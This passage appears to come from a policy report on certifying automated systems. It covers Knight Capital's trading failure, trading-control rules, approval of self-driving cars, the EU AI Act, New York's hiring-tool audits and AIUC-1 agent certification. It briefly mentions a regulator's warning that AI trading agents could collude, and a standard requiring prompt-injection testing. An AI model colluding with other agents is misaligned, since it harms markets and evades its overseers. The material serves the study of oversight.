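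Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the router continued to trade. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working. The older code was safe only if orders did not carry the flag, but incoming orders still did, so those servers began to run Power Peg too. Airbus also responded to a fault by going back to older software, but it chose a complete version that regulators still accepted.

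The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could stop an order. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so enforcing the limit automatically might have stopped the router almost immediately. A limit that tight could also have interrupted legitimate trading, but at that rate the positions would have reached even a $100 million limit in less than a minute.

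### The market access rule

The SEC already had a rule against this kind of failure. It adopted the market access rule in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with its main requirements from July 2011. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* applies the rule to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or similar venue, including those that let customers trade through their connection. A broker must have automatic controls that do two things before an order reaches the market:

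- block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit
- block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate other orders.

At least once a year, the broker must review whether the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. This is self-certification, since no outside assessor examines the controls first. The rule does not require anyone to approve the trading algorithm.

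Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls before the rule took effect and concluded that they were adequate. The review mostly listed the existing controls and verified that they worked as intended. It did not validate them, because it did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

Knight had a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

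In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error but still treated it as a violation. Better wording would not have helped much, because the chief executive and the eight senior employees who had signed similar statements all believed that the controls complied. Certification by a named executive discourages dishonesty and gives the executive a reason to ask questions, but it is much less effective against a mistake that everyone in the firm shares.

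Knight paid $12 million, less than 3% of what the accident cost, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. Unlike TRUSTe, which paid little for poor checks on other companies, Knight had a very strong financial reason to get its controls right. The case is therefore good evidence that liability alone does not produce adequate controls.

Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its trading controls and how it developed and installed software. Knight chose and paid the consultant, but the SEC's staff could object to its choice and received the report at the same time as Knight. This arrangement gives an assessor less reason to be lenient than a private audit does, though the SEC imposed it only after the loss.

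The rule's paperwork is fairly cheap. PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely* gives the SEC's estimate that about 500 brokers each spend 160 hours a year on it. Including outside hardware and software, the cost is about $92,000 per broker, or $46 million for all of them. That total is a tenth of Knight's loss, though it probably leaves out much of the cost of building the controls.

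### The EU's trading-algorithm standard

The EU's rules cover more of an algorithm's life. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, has applied since January 2018, and the UK kept it after leaving the EU. It sets requirements for three periods:

- *Before use*: The firm tests the algorithm away from its live systems and checks that it communicates properly with the exchange. A person chosen by senior management authorises its release. The firm must set limits in advance on the number of products and exchanges, the size and number of orders, and the positions the algorithm can build up.
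- *During use*: Automatic controls block orders with unusual prices, values or volumes, and cap the number of messages sent to an exchange. The trader in charge and an independent risk team both monitor trading as it happens. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that triggers them.
- *Every year*: The firm assesses its own compliance and writes a validation report. It also tests its systems at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

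The firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. This could not have undone the many Knight orders that had already become trades, and someone would first have had to decide to use it. The SEC found that Knight's technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

Another requirement, more relevant to Knight's accident, is that a firm must count how many times an algorithm repeats a strategy. After a set number of repetitions, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. Power Peg's repeated orders would have triggered this control if Knight had set a sensible limit. Supervisors also expect firms to check the running total of child orders against the size of the parent order, since each child order may be small enough to pass checks on its own.

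The invoice agent could have the same control. An average customer pays about 17 bills a day, so the bank link could stop after 50 and wait for a named employee. The limit should not depend on the agent's normal speed, because software stuck in a loop can work much faster than usual.

Under RTS 6, a firm that buys an algorithm remains fully responsible for it. For each material change, the firm must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. An agent vendor could keep such records for its own instructions and tools, but not for a rented model that changes without notice.

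The firm also produces the yearly validation report itself. Its risk managers write it, its internal auditors, if it has any, check it, and its senior managers approve it. The Dutch regulator AFM provides a template that follows the regulation article by article. A report in this format lets a supervisor find gaps quickly, but nobody outside the firm has to test the algorithm or confirm the report's conclusions.

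The American and European rules therefore apply formal approval to controls and people, which is sensible for software that changes often. A regulator could not examine every new version of every trading strategy, but a limit on orders stays the same when the strategy changes, and a supervisor can test the limit by sending an order it should block.

### What supervisors have found

The most detailed recent evidence on how firms apply RTS 6 comes from the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate automatic controls on orders before they reached the market. Firms also released new algorithms cautiously, and some began with small pilot trades that staff checked closely.

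The weaknesses were mostly in testing, documentation and oversight. Some firms simulated too few market conditions or had no written testing procedures. Others had compliance staff who did not understand the algorithms well enough to challenge the traders. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendors' simulations, and some knew little about how the vendors had developed them. A few self-assessments skipped parts of RTS 6, including the rules on outsourcing. Ten firms is a small sample, but the pattern is plausible because a poor simulation is harder to notice than a missing order limit.

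A broker can set a limit that is too high to be useful. A limit of $10 billion, for example, would satisfy a checklist but would not have stopped Knight. FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, covers the market access rule in its annual report (FINRA, 2025). According to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*, some brokers had set unreasonable capital and credit limits.

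Trading controls continue to fail. In November 2026 the FCA told wholesale banks to strengthen theirs after finding monitoring gaps that the banks had missed and failures that had left them with unintended positions, as Jakubowski (2026) reports in *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks*. National supervisors in the EU have also applied the rules differently. ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, issued non-binding guidance in February to make their approaches more consistent.

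A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found only limited use of AI in autonomous trading (Jakubowski, 2026, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*). Good results from existing trading controls are therefore mostly evidence about conventional algorithms. If a model recalibrates itself, many small adjustments can also add up to a large change that nobody has tested.

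Limits on each firm also cannot prevent problems that arise between firms. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a large automated sale of futures contracts helped set off a fall of about 9% in the Dow Jones index, most of which reversed within minutes. The selling program followed its instructions, which took account of trading volume but not price or time. In June 2010 US exchanges began to pause trading in individual stocks whose prices moved too far, whichever firm was responsible. From 2013 they replaced these pauses with "limit up-limit down", a system that also prevents trades outside a set price band. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November 2026 that AI trading agents could collude and amplify price swings (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). A marketwide pause could contain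 the price swings but would probably not detect collusion that moves prices slowly.

### Who approves a self-driving car

Order limits work in trading because blocking an order usually does little harm. A car has fewer safe ways to stop. Braking hard in a fast lane can cause a crash, and a car that stops in front of a fire engine may delay a rescue. Regulators therefore need evidence of how well the software drives, and they have chosen different ways to get it.

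| Approach | Who decides before use | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| US federal self-certification | The maker | In force, with no federal standard for how well software must drive |
| UN and EU type approval | A national authority | UN rules for automated motorway driving since 2021; EU rules for driverless vehicles since 2022 |
| British authorisation | The government | Enacted in 2024, with full operation planned for the second half of 2027 |
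| UL 4600 safety case | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | Voluntary standard, first published in 2020 |

In the United States, carmakers have certified since the 1960s that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes these standards, which cover parts such as brakes, lights and airbags. It buys and tests some vehicles after they go on sale, but does not approve models beforehand. A company that adds driverless software to an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals needs no federal approval for the software. A car that departs from the standards, for example by having no manual controls, may need an exemption. The main type of exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for each maker.

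Federal control comes mainly after sale. A maker that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days and repair it for free, and the agency can investigate and order a recall if the maker refuses. Since 2021 NHTSA has also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars because its driver-assistance system did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, and it sent the repair over the internet. Four months later NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the repair worked, partly because it knew of at least 20 crashes in repaired cars. Self-certification lets a company update its software quickly, but the first independent check on a repair may come after more people have crashed.

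Under type approval, a national authority approves a vehicle type or system before sale, usually after tests by a designated technical service. The authority also checks that the factory's later output matches the approved type. Countries that apply the same UN regulation recognise one another's approvals. This avoids repeated testing but, as with the Common Criteria, one lenient authority can affect every country that accepts its approvals. Approval before sale also failed to expose Volkswagen's emissions software.

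UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway while the driver does something else. It originally allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023. Assessors from the approval authority audit the maker's safety analysis and test the car on a track and on public roads. Under UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates, the maker needs a certificate for its update process, valid for up to three years. It must also go back to the authority if an update affects anything covered by the approval. This resembles the FDA's change control plans for medical AI.

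The EU's 2022 regulation extends type approval to driverless vehicles. As adopted, it limited approvals to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. Member states still decide where the vehicles can operate. A draft UN regulation for automated driving in general was due for a vote in June 2026. It combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety management with a safety case, tests, and monitoring of vehicles in service.

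Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually its maker or software developer, that is legally responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. Type approval does not assign this responsibility. The entity must be of good repute, financially sound and able to carry out its duties. While the software is driving, a person in the driving seat is not guilty of offences such as speeding. The government must set safety principles designed to make the vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than the average driver meets.

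The entity's duties continue after authorisation. The government can fine it, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Giving the regulator false safety information, or withholding safety information, can be a crime, and the person the company nominates to answer for that information may also be liable. These offences are meant to deter conduct like Boeing's failure to pass on its test pilot's result. The scheme has no track record yet, although the government planned to permit small pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026.

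UL 4600, published by Underwriters Laboratories, is a standard for judging the safety case for an autonomous product. It has long lists of topics that the maker's safety case must cover, such as unusual road users, worn sensors, maintenance and misuse. If the maker thinks a topic does not apply, it has to explain why. The standard also requires an independent assessment, but it does not set a required number of test miles or a pass mark.

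UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show when a claim in the safety case is wrong. For example, a maker that claims its car nearly always recognises a closed road could count how often its cars enter one, and set a threshold at which engineers must revise the argument. The method would also work well for agents. For the invoice agent, one indicator could be the number of payments to bank details that changed in the previous week. But the standard largely leaves makers to decide how much risk is acceptable, and no US federal rule requires them to follow it.

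### Permits by place and road type

US federal law does not require approval of driving software, so states set many of the rules for self-driving cars on their roads. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits in stages, first for testing with a safety driver, then for testing without one, and finally for public use. Each permit specifies the conditions in which the cars may drive, such as areas, types of road, speeds and weather. A second agency licenses services that carry passengers.

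These limits offer a way around the problem raised by the RAND estimate of test mileage, that a company can collect enough evidence only by putting many cars on the road. A company can soon collect useful evidence about common crashes from a small fleet. Suppose that human drivers in a district have three injury crashes per million miles. If 100 cars each drive 100 miles a day, they will cover a million miles in 100 days. If they have no injury crashes, the rule of three excludes, with 95% confidence, a rate higher than the human one. During the test, only 100 cars in one district have the software if it is dangerous. After a good result, the regulator can allow more cars or harder roads, where the company has to collect evidence again.

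California's handling of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, shows how fast a state can withdraw permission for driverless cars. In 2022 California let Cruise charge for driverless rides in parts of San Francisco, at night and at up to 30 miles an hour. The state removed most of these limits in August 2023. On 2 October a Cruise car struck a pedestrian whom another car had hit and thrown into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, accusing the company of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise later admitted giving NHTSA a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

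Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has a much better record. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That figure depends on the comparison being fair.

Waymo has an interest in the result, and the figure depends on which human drivers it chose for comparison. However, it has to report crashes to NHTSA, which publishes the data, so outsiders can check part of the calculation. Small errors in the comparison also couldn't explain a gap as large as 82%. The evidence on deaths is weaker because human drivers would be expected to have only about three fatal crashes over that distance.

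California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Fortune reports that several cars had entered a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

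The ban is consistent with the crash figures, because an average over 270 million miles contains very little information about rare situations. If one mile in 100,000 involved a freeway closure, the record would include only about 2,700 such miles. Even if no failures occurred in those miles, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 900 miles. Most of Waymo's miles were probably on city streets, since it opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025.

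The crash count also leaves out dangerous behaviour that happens to injure no one. A car that drives into a road closure has broken traffic rules, whether or not a worker is standing there. Because the cars share their software, any of them might make the same mistake at the next closure.

The permission distinguished between types of road, so California could restrict the cars where the problem arose without closing the whole service. A regulator with only an all-or-nothing licence might have hesitated to act against a company whose cars had apparently prevented many injuries. The invoice agent's operating scope could also be divided, into familiar suppliers, new suppliers and foreign payments. If the agent began to pay fraudulent new suppliers, the certifier could suspend payments to new suppliers and let the others continue.

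A federal recall requires the maker to report a defect and repair it, but it does not automatically take the cars off the road in the meantime. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026) reports that one of the two recalls had no fix yet.

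## Conformity checks and audits in AI law, from 2021

The AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024, extends to AI the system the EU uses for toys, lifts and many other products. The maker checks the product against the EU's safety requirements, with an outside assessor for some riskier types, then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. This system is lighter than the one for vehicles, whose types Europe approves before sale. A 2021 New York City law requires yearly audits of software used to choose among job applicants.

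### How the AI Act sorts systems

The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a category that depends largely on how a system is used. Some are parts of products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices. The rest have sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including biometric identification, hiring, credit scoring, education and policing.

Nannini and colleagues point out that the Act has no legal category for agents. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk, but an agent with the same model and tools that summarises meetings is not. The invoice agent would also fall outside the high-risk rules, however much money it moved, unless it judged people's creditworthiness. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may cover some such agents, but it addresses security, not harm from normal operation. It may not apply to an agent that runs purely as a web service.

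The company that develops a system and sells it under its own name is the provider, and the system's professional users are deployers. A provider can decide that a system on the list poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. It must document its reasons and enter the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments still require providers to register these systems, but with a shorter entry.

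### Who checks the system

The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, control the quality of its data, keep automatic logs and make human oversight possible. The system must also be suitably accurate, robust and secure. The provider presents the evidence in technical documentation. The Act sets no maximum error rate, so the provider must justify the rate it chooses.

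| Type of system | Who assesses it before sale | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring and credit | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | Whoever the product's own law requires | 2 August 2028 |
| Everything else, including the invoice agent | Nobody | Never |

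The provider's own assessment is called internal control. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act and uses the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements. It then checks that its development process and its monitoring after sale match the documentation. For every listed use except biometrics, this procedure involves no notified body, according to the Act's text as reproduced by SpringLex. Regulators can inspect the documents later and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

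The European Commission's *Article 43* explains that biometrics providers can bring in a notified body even when they could do the assessment themselves. A notified body reviews the management system and the documentation, and can run its own tests if the provider's tests are unconvincing. Its certificate lasts at most four years for a listed use and five for a regulated product.

Notified bodies have missed serious faults in other products. Poly Implant Prothèse, a French maker of breast implants, filled many of them with industrial silicone instead of the gel described in its documents. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system and reviewed its design file, but it announced its visits in advance. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. The EU's highest court later held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits or test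 the implants, though it had to act on signs of trouble. The EU's 2017 law on medical devices requires unannounced audits at least once every five years. An assessor who reads only an agent vendor's documents could similarly miss a switch to a cheaper model.

In 2021 the European Commission estimated that an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, would cost €6,000 to €7,000 to bring into line with the rules and another €3,000 to €7,500 to verify. These figures look modest for software that rarely changes, but an agent that needed a new assessment every quarter would cost €12,000 to €30,000 a year to verify.

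### New dates and unfinished standards

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to the dates in the table. It cites late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements as the reasons. Bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025, and most of the Act's other rules since August 2026.

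A harmonised standard turns the Act's general requirements into detailed ones. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider that follows it meets the corresponding legal requirement. Providers may use other methods, but must then show compliance directly.

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 the Act had only one harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems. The Commission announced its citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Standards on risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity were still in development. Providers can therefore gain a presumption of conformity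 for their quality management, but not yet for the accuracy of their systems.

Nannini and colleagues report that more than 1,000 experts have contributed to the standards, and that the committee was reviewing over 400 requests for changes to the risk management draft alone. These unelected experts will largely decide how much testing is enough. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman called for a more open process (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

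The supply of notified bodies was also behind schedule. The amendments let bodies already authorised under certain product laws assess AI in those products for now, if they have shown the necessary competence, but they must apply for authorisation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The EU's experience with medical devices is good reason to expect shortages. In 2023 it extended its deadlines for older devices to 2027 and 2028, largely because notified bodies could not process them in time.

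Each notified body's authorisation will specify the technologies it may assess. The new list of technologies puts "Agentic AI" in a residual category for emerging technologies, separate from generative AI. Most current agents use generative models, so it is unclear which category's code an assessor would need. Very few agents will need a notified body anyway, because internal control covers most of the listed uses.

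The amendments change who chooses the assessor in one narrow case. If the same company develops both a general-purpose model and a system built on it, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for any outside assessment that the Act requires before sale, with exceptions that include regulated products. The Commission assigns the work to a notified body and can withdraw it if the body performs badly, but the provider still pays the body directly. The amendments therefore adopt one Gujarat reform, taking the choice of auditor away from the audited company, but not another, paying auditors from a common pool. Among the listed uses, the change would apply only to biometrics.

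Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments changed little of substance and mainly gave the EU more time. That is fair for listed uses, since the basic requirements and the reliance on internal control remain.

The delay also leaves a large gap in the rules' coverage of existing systems. A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the new date can keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes that design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. An agent that changes often would lose this exemption sooner than a static program, but only if someone classes the changes as significant.

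### A general-purpose agent under the Act

Another example is an office agent that a vendor sells to firms of all kinds. It can read email, search files, run code and connect to outside services. Like the invoice agent, it runs on a rented model.

The vendor first has to decide how many systems it is selling, which determines how many assessments it needs. Nannini and colleagues give the example of an agent that delegates work to three specialised agents. The four agents may count as one system or as four, depending on whether the vendor also sells the specialised ones separately.

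The next step is to classify the agent by its intended purpose. The vendor describes it as a tool for office work, but one customer asks it to rank 200 job applicants, which is a high-risk use. A customer that changes the purpose in this way legally becomes the provider and must assess the system. A small firm would struggle with this assessment because it did not build the agent and has no test results for the model.

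The amended Act requires the original vendor to help such a customer by supplying documentation, disclosing known failures and giving access for testing. This duty does not apply if the vendor has clearly specified that nobody may turn its agent into a high-risk system. A vendor can therefore avoid the duty with a sentence in its terms of service, leaving the customer with an assessment it probably cannot carry out.

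Nannini and colleagues doubt that a general disclaimer would protect a vendor if the agent's design made high-risk uses easy. They advise vendors to block such uses technically as well, or to design for the strictest foreseeable rules. Blocking is difficult for a general-purpose agent. Even if the vendor removed a connection to recruitment software, the customer could still attach CVs to an ordinary email and ask which applicants look best.

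Suppose the vendor instead accepts the high-risk rules and documents 20 tools. If the agent can use any tool at each of three steps, it has 8,000 possible sequences. A 21st tool would add 1,261 more. The vendor cannot test every sequence, so its assessment must rely on limits that hold whatever the agent tries. Nannini and colleagues argue that these limits must be outside the model, for example in an email connection that can only read messages.

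A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that it did not foresee in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. According to The Art of Service, a vendor of compliance material, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count if the provider planned and recorded them at the first assessment. The FDA takes a similar approach to planned changes in medical AI.

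The rule works reasonably well for a planned update, but an agent's behaviour can also change during use. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- *Choosing among documented tools*, or using information found during a task, is normal operation if the provider has tested and recorded it.
- *Unplanned learning from use*, such as retraining on customers' conversations, may be a substantial modification.
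- *Drift* is the hardest to classify. The agent's stored memories may gradually alter its decisions, or it may combine permitted tools in a way that nobody expected.

EU guidance on product law assumes that a software change happens at a specific time, after which someone puts the changed product on the market again, but drift has no such date. A provider can detect some drift by counting errors. If the office agent wrongly rejects 2% of qualified applicants when assessed, it should make about ten such errors among 500 qualified applicants. An alarm set at 17 errors would go off falsely less than 3% of the time and would catch a rise to a 4% error rate almost four times in five. However, somebody has to know which rejected applicants were qualified, and the alarm would miss any new type of error not included in the count.

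Nannini and colleagues concluded in April 2026 that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot meet the Act's requirements, and wrote that this was already the law. Since the postponement, their conclusion affects listed uses only from December 2027. It is sound for drift in general, though a vendor could avoid much of the problem by erasing the agent's memory after each task and fixing its model and tools. Nannini and colleagues also say that the draft standards do not cover agents that delegate to other agents, accumulate memory across sessions or discover new tools.

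### Certified management systems

Many companies are already certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, published in December 2023. A certified company must assign responsibilities, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. The Center for European Policy Analysis lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the certified companies.

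Private certification bodies, not ISO, carry out the audits. They typically review documents first, then interview staff and sample records. They return every year and renew the certificate every three years. Accreditation bodies assess the certification bodies. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets out what auditors of AI management systems need to know and how they should work. It appeared in 2025, after AWS and Anthropic had announced their certificates. CEPA reports that in January 2026 the British accreditation service approved its first certification body for the scheme, the British Standards Institution.

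If the invoice agent's vendor sought a certificate, the auditor might select ten recent updates and look for a test report and a manager's approval for each. Suppose every report shows an error in one payment in 200, and the manager accepted this under the vendor's own risk policy. The vendor could be certified because it followed its procedure, even though the agent makes 5,000 wrong payments a month. The auditor may also have sampled a different product, since a certificate can cover only part of a company's AI work.

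Nannini and colleagues argue that ISO/IEC 42001 cannot replace EN 18286 because the international standard covers risks to the organisation, while the European one covers risks to people outside it. This slightly overstates the contrast, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires companies to assess the effects of their AI on individuals and society. But companies largely decide for themselves which of those effects are acceptable, whereas they cannot waive the requirements of the AI Act.

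EN 18286 is also a standard for management systems, so following it does not show that a given agent works. The AI Act deals with this by requiring two checks, one of the organisation and one of the system's documentation. The provider of a hiring agent does both checks itself. A buyer who wanted an independent opinion could get a management certificate fairly easily, but would have to commission tests of the agent separately.

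### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to have an outside auditor measure the tool's results for bias within the year before its use. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants who live in the city.

The auditor calculates the share of applicants selected from each sex, racial and ethnic group, then divides each share by the highest share among the groups being compared. If a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 180 of 800 women, the rates are 30% and 22.5%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish this result and continue to use the tool.

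The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. The city does not accredit auditors, and the company under audit can choose and pay its own.

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, tested whether employers obeyed the law. 155 student investigators looked for the required documents at 391 employers, as a job applicant would. They found audit reports at 18 and notices to applicants at 13.

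The compliance rate cannot be calculated from these counts, because nobody outside a company could tell whether it used a covered tool. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole criterion, outweighs every other criterion or overrides other conclusions, including a person's. An employer can decide for itself that its recruiters' judgment still counts most, and therefore that its tool is not covered. The 18 reports would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, but 14% if 130 did. Wright and colleagues call this ambiguity "null compliance".

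Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results also had a strong reason to withhold them or stop using the tool. A published ratio below 0.8 could help an applicant who sued, while a first violation of the audit law carried a fine of at most $500.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed auditors and others working under the law. They found that lobbying had helped narrow the definition of a covered tool, and that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors. People in the field also disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

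The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about these tools. Few applicants would know enough to complain, and three quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the department. The department had also surveyed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. This comparison is stronger evidence of poor enforcement than the students' counts, because both reviews covered the same companies.

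Even a properly enforced yearly audit would suit agents badly, because yearly figures can hide the effect of an update. Suppose that a hiring agent selects 30% of men throughout the year. It selects 28.5% of women for the first eleven months, then 15% in the last month, after an update. With equal numbers of applicants each month, the yearly impact ratio is still 0.91. An auditor would have to calculate the ratio for each version to see that it had fallen to 0.5.

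### The case that such laws build capacity

Supporters of these laws can argue that good assessors, methods and records appear only after a law creates demand for them. The AI Act has already produced a standard, a procedure for authorising assessors and a duty on model suppliers to give system providers the information they need. New York's law gave auditors a common measure and some early practice. Its duties were also clear enough for students and the comptroller to find violations or gaps. Later laws, including those on auditors of frontier AI developers, can try to avoid these problems, and private standards for agents can draw on the same experience.

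This is plausible, but practice helps only if assessors do the right work. Gujarat had a full market of pollution auditors for more than a decade before the trial, and they routinely reported false readings. Auditors of management systems may become good at sampling approvals without learning to test an agent. Delay can also discourage investment. An assessor that prepared for the EU's original deadline of August 2026 must wait 16 more months for the first rules to apply.

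The AI Act requires a provider that exempts a listed system from the high-risk rules to register it in a database, so regulators can at least find the decision and ask for the reasons. If New York similarly required employers to register every hiring tool they considered exempt, the city would know which decisions to check, and researchers could calculate how many employers with covered tools had published an audit.

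## Certificates for AI agents, from 2025

The AI Act does not require anyone to assess the invoice agent, but its vendor can pay for a private certificate. Since 2025, companies have offered certificates that cover an agent's tools and permissions as well as its maker's procedures. The main one is AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup that also insures agents. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reported that AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including a co-founder of Anthropic.

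### What AIUC-1 requires

In July 2026 AIUC sent the text of its standard to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial authorities that was consulting on the use of AI. The version attached to AIUC's *Response to Consultation* has 51 requirements in six areas.

| Area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data away from other customers |
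| Security | 10 | Have outsiders test the agent with prompt injection and similar attacks |
| Safety | 12 | Test the agent before release, and have outsiders test it for harmful outputs |
| Reliability | 4 | Stop the agent from using its tools in unauthorised ways |
| Accountability | 15 | Name a person to approve each type of important change |
| Society | 2 | Guard against use of the agent in cyberattacks or to make weapons of mass destruction |

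An audit firm accredited by AIUC examines the vendor's controls once a year. AIUC runs the technical tests itself, reviews all the material and issues the certificate. Six requirements call for outside tests at least every three months. The tests cover attacks, harmful outputs, outputs beyond the agent's purpose, invented facts, tool use and any other risks the vendor has listed. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with AIUC and one of its auditors, describes the result as a 100-page report that replaces about 70% of the questions buyers usually send to vendors.

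Which requirements apply to an agent depends on what it can do and where it works, and AIUC's public registry marks which controls are mandatory. According to the filing, at least five of the 51 requirements are optional, including human review of high-risk outputs and a way for users to pause or stop the agent. Human approval for sensitive tool use is a supplemental control. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a certified agent has any of these safeguards.

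The requirements also set no maximum error rate. The reliability area covers invented facts and unauthorised tool calls, but an agent that pays the wrong one of two approved suppliers has done neither. The invoice agent's vendor could list wrong payments among its own risks, and AIUC would then have to test for them. If the vendor left them out, the agent could be certified without anyone measuring how often it makes wrong payments.

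The rule on changes is loose for an agent that makes a million payments a month. Vendors must define which changes need formal approval, and the standard's example of a material change is one that moves test performance by 10%. If the invoice agent's share of correct payments fell from 99.99% to 99%, the change would be well under 10%, but wrong payments would rise from 100 a month to 10,000.

### Auditors and certified companies

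Lenny Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* names Schellman, an American audit firm, as the first accredited auditor. Schellman presents AIUC-1 as a technical complement to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for how organisations manage AI. Coalfire (2026), a cybersecurity company, received provisional accreditation in May, and Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm, announced full accreditation in November.

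The British Standards Institution (BSI) sells an audit of the vendor's policies, processes and operating controls as part of the AIUC-1 scheme. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* advertises accreditation from three national bodies, but that accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001 audits. The accreditation for AIUC-1 comes from AIUC, which owns the standard. Zeltser contrasts this with ISO/IEC 42001, whose certifiers are overseen by accreditation bodies that do not own the standard.

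Certified companies come from several industries. AI Era's online wiki entry *AIUC-1* lists the voice company ElevenLabs, the automation company UiPath and the customer service software company Intercom. KPMG says it is the first of the four largest accounting firms to have a certified AI capability. The closest match to the invoice agent is BlackLine, which sells accounting software to large companies. BlackLine announced in November that it was the first certified "agentic financial operations platform" (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

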